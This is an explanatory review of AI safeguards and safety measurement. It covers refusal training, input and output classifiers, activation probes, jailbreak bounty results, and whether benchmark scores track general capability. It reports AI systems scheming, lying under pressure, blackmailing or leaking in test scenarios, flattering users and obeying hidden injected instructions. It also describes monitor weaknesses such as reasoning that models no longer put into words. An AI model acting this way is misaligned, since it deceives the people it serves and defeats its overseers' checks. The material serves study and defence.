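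SecureBio reported the problem on October 30, 2026, and OpenAI supplied updated versions a week later. The production classifiers blocked every request throughout, so ordinary users would have been protected. SecureBio still considers refusals by the model an important second layer, because a user might get past the classifiers and OpenAI can switch the classifiers off for trusted customers. The refusal rate on harmful requests doesn't measure whether the update also made the model refuse legitimate biology questions. SecureBio has a separate benchmark, BioTIER, that includes both harmless and hazardous requests.

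Refusal training can also fail when a model acts as an agent, using tools to carry out a task in several steps. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. With access to tools, the model completed 48–55% of harmful tasks even though nobody had tried to get around its safeguards.

### Input and output classifiers

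A classifier safeguard is a second model that reads the conversation and estimates whether it is harmful. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a version they developed at Anthropic. They start with a "constitution", which lists permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A helpful-only model writes requests and answers of both kinds. The team translates and rewords them, adds simulated attacks and many harmless conversations, and trains two classifiers on the resulting data. Developers can cover a new danger by changing the constitution and generating new examples.

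The input classifier reads the user's request. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it, and after each token estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system stops the answer. A lower threshold catches more harmful answers but interrupts more harmless ones, as with the monitors for image classifiers.

The first prototype had very strict thresholds. Sharma and colleagues invited outsiders to attack it with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The attackers tried to get answers to questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers then ran a random tenth of these prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with different safeguards. They counted an attack as successful if the answer had at least half the detail of a typical answer from a helpful-only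 model.

| Safeguards | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None (helpful-only model) | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Refusal training stopped only about an eighth of the attacks that worked on the helpful-only model. This comparison puts refusal training at a disadvantage, because the testers had written their prompts to get past a model that already had it. But they were also trying to get past the classifiers, which stopped nearly all of the remaining attacks. The attack success rate was low even on the helpful-only model, probably because testers had often changed the meaning of the questions to avoid being blocked.

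The prototype was unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a second version with a longer list of permitted content and new thresholds. They based its classifiers on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku to save computing power. They then tested how well this version protected against chemical-weapons requests, using 5,681 attacks of kinds that were not in the training data. This set excluded attacks that failed even on a helpful-only model.

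Adding classifiers to a model with refusal training reduced the share of the attacks that succeeded from 86% to less than 5%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

The team also tested a strong generic alternative, which was to instruct a capable general model to judge the conversation. They tried this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in three ways, including one where it reasoned step by step and one where it first saw 32 examples. The trained classifiers were based on a smaller model and needed less computing power, yet they blocked more attacks than any of these and refused fewer ordinary requests. Safety-specific training therefore helped more here than general ability. Generic improvements still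 helped the classifiers, which generally caught more attacks when the team used larger models, more training data or more ways of rewording the examples.

### Monitors that read internal activity

At every layer, a language model turns each token into a long list of numbers called activations. An activation monitor, or probe, is a small classifier that reads these numbers instead of the text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces probes back to research on what information a network's activations contain. Researchers have since used probes to detect high-stakes conversations and signs of deceptive intent, often earlier and with less computation than classifiers that read text.

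Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, use a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. If $\psi_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, $W$ the list of weights and $b$ a constant, the probe calculates

$$z_t=W^{T}\psi_t+b,\qquad P(\text{harmful})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_t}}.$$

A single unusual token can produce a high score by accident, so during training the team averages the scores of 16 neighbouring tokens. Suppose one token scores 8 and the 15 around it score −4. A score of 8 corresponds to a 99.97% probability of harm, but the average score is −3.25, which corresponds to less than 4%.

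Another difficulty is that each training conversation has only one label, harmful or harmless, while a harmful conversation may begin innocently. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to treat innocent openings as signs of harm. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each position in proportion to $e^{z}$, where $z$ is the averaged score, so a passage that scores 2 counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −4. This lets the probe treat the opening as harmless with little penalty, and it heavily penalizes confident false alarms in harmless conversations.

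Probes need little computing power because the language model has already calculated the activations. For a model with 27 billion parameters, a probe on all layers takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate text classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

The best probe and two text classifiers were each set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary conversations. On about 7,000 conversations from earlier attacks, the probe let through about 1.4% of harmful exchanges, doing better than the smaller classifier and almost as well as the larger one. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier worked better than either alone, because the two made different mistakes. The team chose the weights for this average using the test data, which may exaggerate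 the gain, but equal weights did nearly as well.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four complete systems, each designed to fix a problem with the one before. The first has separate input and output classifiers. Its output classifier processes only the answer, which may look harmless without the request. The second uses an exchange classifier, which processes the request and the answer. To reduce computation, the third screens all traffic with a small classifier and sends only about 10% of it to a larger one. The fourth uses a probe for the screening and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a text classifier, whose score it combines with the probe's.

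| System | Computing cost (oldest = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused | High-risk attacks found | Attempts by testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

An attack counted as high-risk if it got at least half-detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. The clearest improvement is in how much computation the safeguards add. The newest system adds less than 1% to the computation needed to run the model, compared with about 24% for the oldest, assuming the oldest matched the system from 2025. The refusal rate changed less than the paper's headline comparison suggests. The paper compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but the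 oldest system tested here had a rate of only 0.073%.

The evidence for better protection is weaker because testers found so few attacks. If the newest system were as vulnerable as the oldest, there would still be about a 12% chance of testers finding at most one high-risk attack. Across the three newer systems, testers found 8 high-risk attacks in 993,000 attempts, less than half the oldest system's rate. This makes a real improvement likely, although the systems protected different models and the rewards for testers changed.

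Probes are harder to use for other kinds of misuse. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) points out that legitimate defensive work in cybersecurity can look very similar to preparation for an attack. To improve accuracy, the paper replaces the linear probe with a small recurrent network, which carries information from one token to the next. It also notes that checking every token is practical only if engineers build the probe into the software that runs the model.

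Monitors can also look for unwanted behaviour by the model itself. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, now concentrates on research that could help safety work within 18 months, including ways to detect misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words. Monitors that read activations are becoming more urgent because newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning. Anthropic found this with Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. General progress can therefore weaken a safeguard that depends on reading what a model writes.

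Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in its *Technical primer* (2026) that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and warns that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.

### Safety prompts, larger models and longer reasoning

The safeguard that needs the fewest resources is a safety prompt, an instruction to behave safely that developers put before the user's request. It requires no training and very little computing power. Li and colleagues reviewed 40 benchmarks for the safety of agents and found that such prompts consistently improved safety only modestly. Across four of the benchmarks, they reduced unsafe behaviour by about 5–10%. Even if those figures mean percentage points, an agent that acts unsafely in half of its tasks would still do so in at least 40%. The benchmarks' own creators reported these figures, but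 the tests differed enough in design that their agreement is some evidence that the gains are modest.

Warning agents of danger in a prompt has little effect, and several benchmarks suggest this is because agents often already recognise that an action is unsafe and take it anyway. Removing the tools an agent needs to take the action can work much better. In one study of scheming, in which an agent uses deception to pursue goals that conflict with those of its users, removing a single tool lowered the rate of scheming from 59% to 3%.

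Larger models are not reliably safer. In BAD-ACTS, a benchmark where one compromised agent tries to manipulate others into harmful actions, larger models were often more vulnerable than smaller ones. Li and colleagues also tested two OpenAI models from the same family, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, which have about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. The three tests in the next table measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, obeys malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads as an agent, and breaks ethical or legal rules to reach a target.

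| Unsafe behaviour | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (AgentHarm) | 6% | 10% |
| Hidden instructions (AgentDojo) | 55% | 50% |
| Breaking rules to reach a target (ODCV-Bench) | 33% | 39% |

The larger model did slightly better on one test and slightly worse on the other two. All three differences are small enough to be due to chance, so a sixfold increase in size had no clear effect on safety.

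Longer reasoning can make agents safer but may also make them less useful. In IS-Bench, which simulates 161 household situations, agents acted more safely when they reasoned step by step about safety, but they completed fewer tasks. An agent that does less has fewer opportunities to cause harm, so researchers would have to compare agents that complete the same number of tasks to see how much the reasoning itself improved safety.

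Classifiers that work well in chat may work less well for agents. Sharma and colleagues tested only a chatbot with preset questions. In PsySafe, a benchmark for groups of agents, standard input filters missed most of the danger because it emerged in the conversation between agents rather than in the first prompt. In AgentLeak, another benchmark, checking only the final output would miss 41.7% of privacy violations. Developers of agents may therefore have to check messages and tool use as well as the user's request and the final answer.

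### How the gains hold up against people who adapt

Testing a safeguard against a fixed set of attacks can overstate its protection, because real attackers learn from their failures. In the image experiments, a perturbation radius limits how much an attacker can change an image, which sometimes makes it possible to prove that no attack within that limit will succeed. People can type anything into a chatbot, so developers rely instead on red teaming, in which testers try to break the system and change their methods as they go.

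Anthropic invited 405 people to test the 2025 prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about dangerous weapons. An attack that worked on all ten questions could earn up to $15,000, but nobody found one. The best tester got fully detailed answers to six questions across all attempts combined. Testers learned which of their answers had passed, which a real attacker usually wouldn't know. But Anthropic paid for answers with half the full detail, so testers had little reason to seek more detailed ones.

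One report seemed to succeed at first, but this was due to a mistake in the surrounding software, not the classifiers. The mistake let the model write up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged the answer. Developers therefore have to test the whole system as well as the classifier.

Later systems held up less well than the prototype, which probably did well partly because it refused almost half of all traffic. When Cunningham and colleagues had testers attack separate input and output classifiers set to refuse very little, four attacks got at least half-detailed answers to every target question, after an average of 27 hours' work each. One such attack succeeded against the exchange classifier and took 100 hours to find. Paid testers found none against the two-stage system, but experts working outside the bounty programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. About 1,736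 hours of testing found no such attack against the version with a probe. That is less testing than the prototype withstood, and it is weak evidence that no such attack exists, since paid testers missed the attacks on the two-stage system.

Attackers can automate their search for weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company has met its goal of building a red-teaming method that finds at least as much as all its bounty participants combined. Anthropic compared an automated system with bounties it ran on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. Developers can use such a system to find and fix weaknesses before release, but an attacker with similar tools could find more than the bounty results suggest.

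A safeguard can still be useful if some attacks get through, for example because getting around it may make the model's answers worse. Two types of attack that could evade the older classifiers lowered Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. But since one type did less damage than the other, attackers may be able to find methods that do even less.

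Partial protection also adds up when a dangerous project has many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this using their best tester's result. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting all $N$ answers is

$$0.6^{N},$$

which is about 8% for five steps and 0.6% for ten. The actual protection could be much weaker. An attacker who finds a method that works on one question can often use it on the next, and may be able to get missing answers elsewhere.

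## Comparisons across many models: safety scores and general capability

The fairest tests of a safeguard compare versions of the same model with and without it. But developers usually change many things at once when they release a new model, so a higher score on a safety benchmark may come from safety work or from greater general capability. To find out which benchmarks are affected, researchers have compared scores across dozens of models. In 2024, Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined mostly tracked general capability. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such capability gains as safety progress. Researchers have since also found that more capable models are not reliably safer, but that the correlations between capability and safety scores depend heavily on the metric and models chosen.

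### From a table of scores to a correlation

Ren and colleagues started with a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, which cover skills such as mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. They analysed 26 chat models separately from 27 base models, which have no post-training. They rescaled every column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 so that easy and hard tests would be on the same scale.

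Principal component analysis then reduced the 12 columns to one. If $z_1,\dots,z_{12}$ are a model's rescaled scores, the method looks for weights $w_1,\dots,w_{12}$, with squares that add up to 1, for which

$$\text{capability score}=w_1z_1+w_2z_2+\dots+w_{12}z_{12}$$

varies as much as possible from model to model. Benchmarks that rise and fall with the others get larger weights. This one number captured 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' scores and 78.3% in the base models'. One of the researchers later wrote that a plain average would probably have led to very similar results.

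The last step was to rank the models twice, by capability score and by safety score, and compare the rankings. If $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks and $n$ the number of models, the rank correlation (without ties) is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Ren and colleagues call this the capabilities correlation and give it as a percentage. Identical rankings give 100%, unrelated rankings about 0%, and opposite rankings −100%. Before calculating it, the researchers reversed some safety scores so that a higher score always meant a safer model.

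An invented example with five models and two capability tests shows the whole calculation. When scores on the two tests tend to rise together, both weights are $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71.

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Capability score | Capability rank | Safety score | Safety rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 | −1.0 | 4 | 60 | 4 |
| B | 50 | 30 | −1.5 | 5 | 40 | 5 |
| C | 60 | 40 | −0.5 | 3 | 80 | 2 |
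| D | 70 | 60 | 1.0 | 2 | 75 | 3 |
| E | 80 | 70 | 2.0 | 1 | 90 | 1 |

Only C and D swap places, so the squared rank differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. Someone who knew only the capability scores could predict the safety ranking almost perfectly.

Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 40% as low, while their capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%. They also compared safety scores with the computing power used to train each model and mostly got similar results. For image classifiers, they used accuracy on ImageNet as the capability score.

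### Results for the models of 2024

The chat models were open ones such as Llama 3 and Qwen 1.5, which are far weaker than current models, so the results are best treated as evidence about older models.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | The classifier recognises unaltered photographs chosen for their difficulty | 97.9% |
| QuALITY | The model answers questions about long texts | 88.8% |
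| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Chatbot Arena | People prefer its answers | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| GCG | It resists jailbreaks that a program has optimised | −28.4% |
| Gradient attacks on ImageNet | The classifier withstands small worst-case changes | −41.8% |
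| Sycophancy | The model does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on ETHICS and TruthfulQA depend mainly on knowledge, which larger models have more of. More capable models did worse on the sycophancy test, which measures what a model tends to do. Ren and colleagues suggest this distinction between knowledge and tendencies but warn against relying on it without measuring how each benchmark correlates with capability. Their example is adversarial robustness, where the arguments for studying difficult photographs and gradient attacks sound alike, but the two kinds of robustness correlate with capability in opposite directions.

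The share of benchmarks that tracked capability, about half, depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. Ren and colleagues included QuALITY and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, because researchers use both to study how people could supervise systems that know more than they do. Ren and colleagues also included Chatbot Arena as a measure of alignment with human preferences. Later studies use GPQA and Chatbot Arena to measure capability, and leaving such tests out would lower the share.

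Some of the negative correlations also have simple explanations. A model scores well on WMDP by getting questions about dangerous subjects wrong, so a model that knows more will score worse unless its developers have suppressed that knowledge. The figure for gradient attacks comes from 63 networks, nearly all adversarially trained, including the same ResNet-50 trained at 14 strengths. Adversarial training usually raises robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy, so the −41.8% may largely reflect how much of this training each network had. That makes it poor evidence of what happens when an ordinary network becomes more accurate.

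Post-training also affects the correlation. For jailbreaks written by people, it was −79.2% among base models but −31.4% among chat models. Weak base models probably resisted partly because they couldn't produce a usable harmful answer. With 26 unrelated models, chance alone would produce a correlation beyond about ±39% one time in 20. Two of the three jailbreak results for chat models fall inside that range, and the third, at −42.8%, is just outside it. Even the third is weak evidence, because eight of the 26 models were different sizes of Qwen 1.5 and therefore related.

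### How one score can mix safety and ability

A metric can look like a safety measure but mostly measure accuracy. One example is the Brier score, which is used to measure calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a correlation of 98.5% with accuracy among image classifiers and 95.5% among chat models. Root mean square (RMS) calibration error, another measure of calibration, had correlations of only 15.2% and 20.1%.

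A simple version of the Brier score takes a model's confidence $c$ in its answer and averages $(1-c)^2$ over right answers and $c^2$ over wrong ones, so lower is better. Suppose the model is right in a share $a$ of the cases where it reports confidence $c$. Its average score in those cases is

$$a(1-c)^2+(1-a)c^2=\underbrace{(a-c)^2}_{\text{calibration error}}+\underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{refinement}}.$$

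The first term is zero if the confidence matches the share of right answers. The second term doesn't depend on the reported confidence, and it shrinks as $a$ approaches 1. RMS calibration error is the square root of the first term's average, so it leaves out refinement.

| Model | Accuracy | Reported confidence | Calibration error | Refinement | Brier score | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
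| Weak, calibrated | 60% | Always 60% | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0 |
| Strong, too cautious | 95% | Always 85% | 0.010 | 0.0475 | 0.0575 | 0.10 |
| Strong, corrected | 95% | Always 95% | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0 |

The strong but badly calibrated model has a far better Brier score than the weak, perfectly calibrated one. A developer could therefore report a better Brier score as improved calibration when the model had only become more accurate. The score still works well for comparing the last two rows, because correcting the confidence leaves accuracy unchanged, so the whole improvement comes from calibration.

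Leaving out refinement also has a drawback. If a model always reports 60% confidence, a runtime monitor can't use that confidence to tell which answers are more likely to be wrong. Suppose another model with the same overall accuracy reports 90% confidence on half of its answers and 30% on the rest, and each figure matches its accuracy on those answers. It is equally well calibrated, but its refinement term is 0.15 instead of 0.24, and a monitor could reject the low-confidence half. Part of what the Brier score adds to calibration error is therefore useful for safety.

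### Honesty and harm in newer models

Several of the same researchers then built a benchmark to measure honesty separately from factual accuracy, as the two are usually mixed together. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model believes and that someone is meant to accept. The researchers first give the model a task that pressures it to state something false about a fact, such as the poverty rate in the United States. They then ask neutral questions about the same fact to establish what the model believes. A model that is simply mistaken gives the same wrong answer both times and counts as honest.

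Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87.3%) but lied more often under pressure (a correlation of −59.9% with honesty). Part of this result may come from the scoring. The honesty score counts every case without a lie as honest, even when a model has no consistent belief to contradict, and this probably helps smaller models more. Still, capable models differed a lot, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet lying in 26.6% of cases and Grok 2 in 63.0%.

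Other comparisons showed little relation in either direction. *PropensityBench* (Ren et al., 2025), which measures how readily models choose harmful actions when working as agents, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 (given as 10%) between safety and Chatbot Arena ratings. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the highest ratings and one of the strongest tendencies towards harmful actions, while Claude 4 Sonnet was much safer than most models rated above it.

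*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tests how more recent models handle human rights in everyday situations. It scores both their capability and how well they avoid physical and social harm.

| Change of model | Change in capability | Change in harm score (higher is safer) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.71 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.61 | +0.11 |
| Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash | +0.58 | +0.05 |

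GPT-6.1 Sol was the most capable of the 15 models by 0.54 points. Its harm score was barely above that of Kimi K2.6, which was 1.06 points less capable, so a large difference in capability came with almost no difference in safety. Comparing models from the same developer removes some, but not all, of the differences in training.

### An audit of four agent benchmarks

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested whether it matters which safety score a developer uses when choosing a model for an agent based on a single score. They ran up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four benchmarks with the official software. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. In InjecAgent and AgentDojo, the model is the agent and has to ignore malicious instructions hidden in its data. In AgentHarm, it receives harmful multi-step tasks.

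R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records found). Suppose a program labels everything unsafe without reading it. Its recall is 1, and its precision equals the share of records that really are unsafe, $\pi$. Its score is therefore

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=\frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}.$$

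In R-Judge, 301 of 571 records are unsafe, a share of $\pi=0.527$, so a program that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.690. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although they could distinguish unsafe from harmless records to some extent. o3-mini, one of the best models at recognising harmless records, labelled 97% of them correctly but scored only 0.702. An agent supervisor that always raises the alarm would be useless, but F1 hardly penalises it. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of unsafe and harmless records labelled correctly, gives the program 0.5, the same as random guessing.

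Whether R-Judge looks like a capability test also depends on the metric. Wang and colleagues compared 20 models' R-Judge scores with their results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The correlation was 0.76 for F1 and 0.71 for balanced accuracy, but only 0.16 for the share of harmless records labelled correctly, even though all three metrics were calculated from the same answers.

A comparison of fewer than ten models can produce a convincing pattern by chance. Early in Wang and colleagues' project, models that were better at recognising harmless records in R-Judge seemed worse at refusing harmful tasks in AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64 among seven models. Among 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When the researchers drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The correlation between MMLU scores and recognising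 harmless records also fell, from 0.85 among the first nine models to 0.16 among 20.

The three benchmarks that most models completed ranked them very differently. Every score below runs from 0 to 1, and higher is safer.

| Model | Harmless records recognised (R-Judge) | Hidden instructions resisted (InjecAgent) | Harmful tasks not completed (AgentHarm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
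| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest of the 18 models, had the best AgentHarm score. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so the score could reflect either refusals or failed attempts. If it reflects failed attempts, a more capable model that refused no more often would score much worse.

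Li and colleagues had already found a similar disagreement when they ran 12 models on four agent benchmarks. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0.25 on average for four random rankings. The benchmarks gave 0.10. Such disagreement means that a developer can't use one score in place of another, but Wang and colleagues point out that it doesn't make any of the benchmarks invalid, because resisting hidden instructions and refusing harmful requests are different things.

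Scores correlated more strongly when two tests measured nearly the same behaviour. AgentHarm and a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks both measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, and their scores had a correlation of 0.72 after Wang and colleagues adjusted for MMLU and GPQA results. The plausible range for that correlation is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, because many of the models came from the same few developers.

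General knowledge predicted usefulness better than it predicted safety. The combined MMLU and GPQA score had a correlation of 0.60 with success at ordinary customer-service tasks. Its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 among 21 models and −0.16 among 40. Mistral Large blackmailed someone or leaked information in 85% of these scenarios, and o3-mini in 1%. After adjustment for knowledge, differences between developers accounted for about a third of the remaining variation in how models ranked on these scenarios, and more than half of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. Safety training may explain these differences, but developers also differ in their data, model sizes and general methods.

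### Whether safety benchmarks agree with one another

If two benchmarks both measure bias, they should rank models in roughly the same order. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. They sorted the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal. They then dropped eight benchmarks because the models' scores were too close together or the results depended on how the answers were formatted.

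Benchmarks for the same capability concept usually ranked the models similarly, but benchmarks for the same safety concept often did not. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many pairs of benchmarks had correlations near or below zero. The pattern was similar for models released before and after October 2024.

Model rankings on reasoning tests matched rankings on knowledge tests about as well as they matched rankings on other reasoning tests, so the two kinds of test may measure much the same thing. Benchmarks for several safety concepts, including ethics and privacy, were also more strongly correlated with capability than with other benchmarks for the same concept. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was negative.

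Scores on BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, can reflect reasoning ability as well as bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons poorly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to those from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases, so a company could report progress on bias when its model had only become better at reasoning.

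Test format also affected how closely benchmarks agreed. Benchmarks in which a language model grades free-form answers tended to agree with one another, whatever they were supposed to measure. In one analysis, a shared format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept. Two benchmarks may therefore agree partly because their graders make similar mistakes.

Desai and colleagues don't conclude that safety benchmarks are badly made. A concept such as bias may cover several separate problems, and a model can have one without the others. Refusal and over-refusal, for example, are worth measuring separately because neither score alone would show whether a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Models that refused more harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones too, so the two kinds of benchmark ranked them in opposite orders.

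### What follows from a correlation

A high capabilities correlation means that a better score alone is no evidence of safety work. If a company's new model does better on ETHICS than its old one, greater general ability is enough to explain the improvement. But with a correlation of 82.2%, general ability accounts for only about two-thirds of the variation in the models' ranks. The rest could come from safety training, other design choices or chance.

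The correlation doesn't show whether a safety method works on a given model. Suppose five models of increasing capability score 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 on a safety benchmark, and a new training method adds 8 points to each. Every model is now safer, but the correlation is still 100%. Comparing each model with its earlier version, or with the score its capability would predict, reveals the gain. The fourth model now scores 88 where the original trend predicts 80, and those 8 points are differential safety progress. Taori and colleagues used the same idea to define effective robustness for image classifiers.

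A high correlation also does not make a property unimportant. Detectors probably get better at detecting pedestrians in poor light as their general accuracy improves, but that does not make missing a pedestrian any less dangerous. The correlation only suggests that generic improvement may be one way to fix the problem.

Low correlations are just as easy to misread. A benchmark would have a correlation near zero if it scored models at random or had too few questions to rank them reliably. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good.

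Correlations can also arise from differences that have nothing to do with ability. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) compared ten models in ten languages. Across the 100 combinations, attacks succeeded less often where general knowledge scores were higher (a correlation of −0.47). Some models and some languages are safer than others overall, which can produce such a correlation. Attacks succeeded 34.5% of the time in English and 48.3% in Spanish, though average knowledge scores in the two languages were only 1.5 points apart. After the researchers subtracted the average for each model and each language, the correlation was −0.03, meaning that a model with an unusually high knowledge score in a particular language was no safer in it.

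Even a benchmark that is independent of capability may measure harm poorly. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only for risks the designers had already specified, and 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguish harms by severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale.

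Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how common such requests are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. In a collection of real conversations, 0.05% of requests were about self-harm and 5.93% were for sexual content. By the formula, the model would answer a harmful request about self-harm roughly once in every 90,000 requests, and one for sexual content once in every 110. (The paper's own figure for sexual content is lower and doesn't follow from the formula.) These estimated frequencies differ by a factor of about 800, although the refusal rates are fairly close. Risk also depends on severity, though, and one harmful answer about self-harm may do more damage than many answers with sexual content.

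### Recommendations and objections

Ren and colleagues recommend that every new safety benchmark report its capabilities correlation, and that designers prefer measures that don't rise with capability. They say developers should claim progress in safety only when they have made differential progress, and they advise safety teams to focus on problems that making models larger won't solve by itself. In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post that accompanied the paper, they argue that resources for safety may be scarce if AI automates AI research, so teams shouldn't use them on goals that amount to making models more intelligent.

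A simpler remedy would be to compare safety methods only on the same model. Ren and colleagues reply that such norms tend not to last. Early researchers on corrupted images used measures that took ordinary accuracy into account, but later work moved towards measures that rise with capability. They therefore want the benchmark itself to control for capability, as RMS calibration error does. This is a reasonable precaution for public leaderboards, where nobody can hold the model fixed, but comparing methods on the same model is still better evidence of whether a particular method works.

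A reader of the post objected that newer models are usually both more capable and better protected, because developers have had more time to work on safety. A correlation may then reflect the history of the field instead of a property of the benchmark. If developers started removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, the negative correlation for WMDP could turn positive. Someone could lower a benchmark's correlation by adding models with strong safety training to the comparison. One of the paper's authors agreed that the correlations aren't causal and depend on the models and capability tests chosen, but called them a practical starting point. The author added that the method makes most sense for models built with the same mix of techniques.

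The correlations can also change as models improve. On TruthfulQA, larger models at first scored worse because they repeated more misconceptions, but scores later rose with size. Ren and colleagues think the same could happen with sycophancy. A team that chose its projects by today's correlations might therefore abandon a problem too early, or spend years on one that would have gone away on its own.

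Their long-term aim makes the measure even harder to interpret. They hope for training methods that tie safety to capability, so that later general progress improves both. If developers adopted such a method everywhere, the relevant benchmark would have a high capabilities correlation because the safety work had succeeded. This may already be happening on TruthfulQA, where the correlation was 81.2% for chat models and 69.7% for base models. To find out whether post-training caused that difference, researchers would have to compare the same base models with and without it.

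## What deployed systems show

Field records show how many people a system hurts, which benchmarks can only approximate, and can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. But a deployed system combines many design methods with conventional engineering and human support, so its record rarely shows which of them made it safe. For example, Waymo's driverless cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas, but nobody can attribute that difference to a single method of designing neural networks.

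### Waymo's crash record

Waymo runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities. In its own safety analysis, Waymo compares the crashes its cars had over the 271.3 million miles they drove up to June 2026 with those human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
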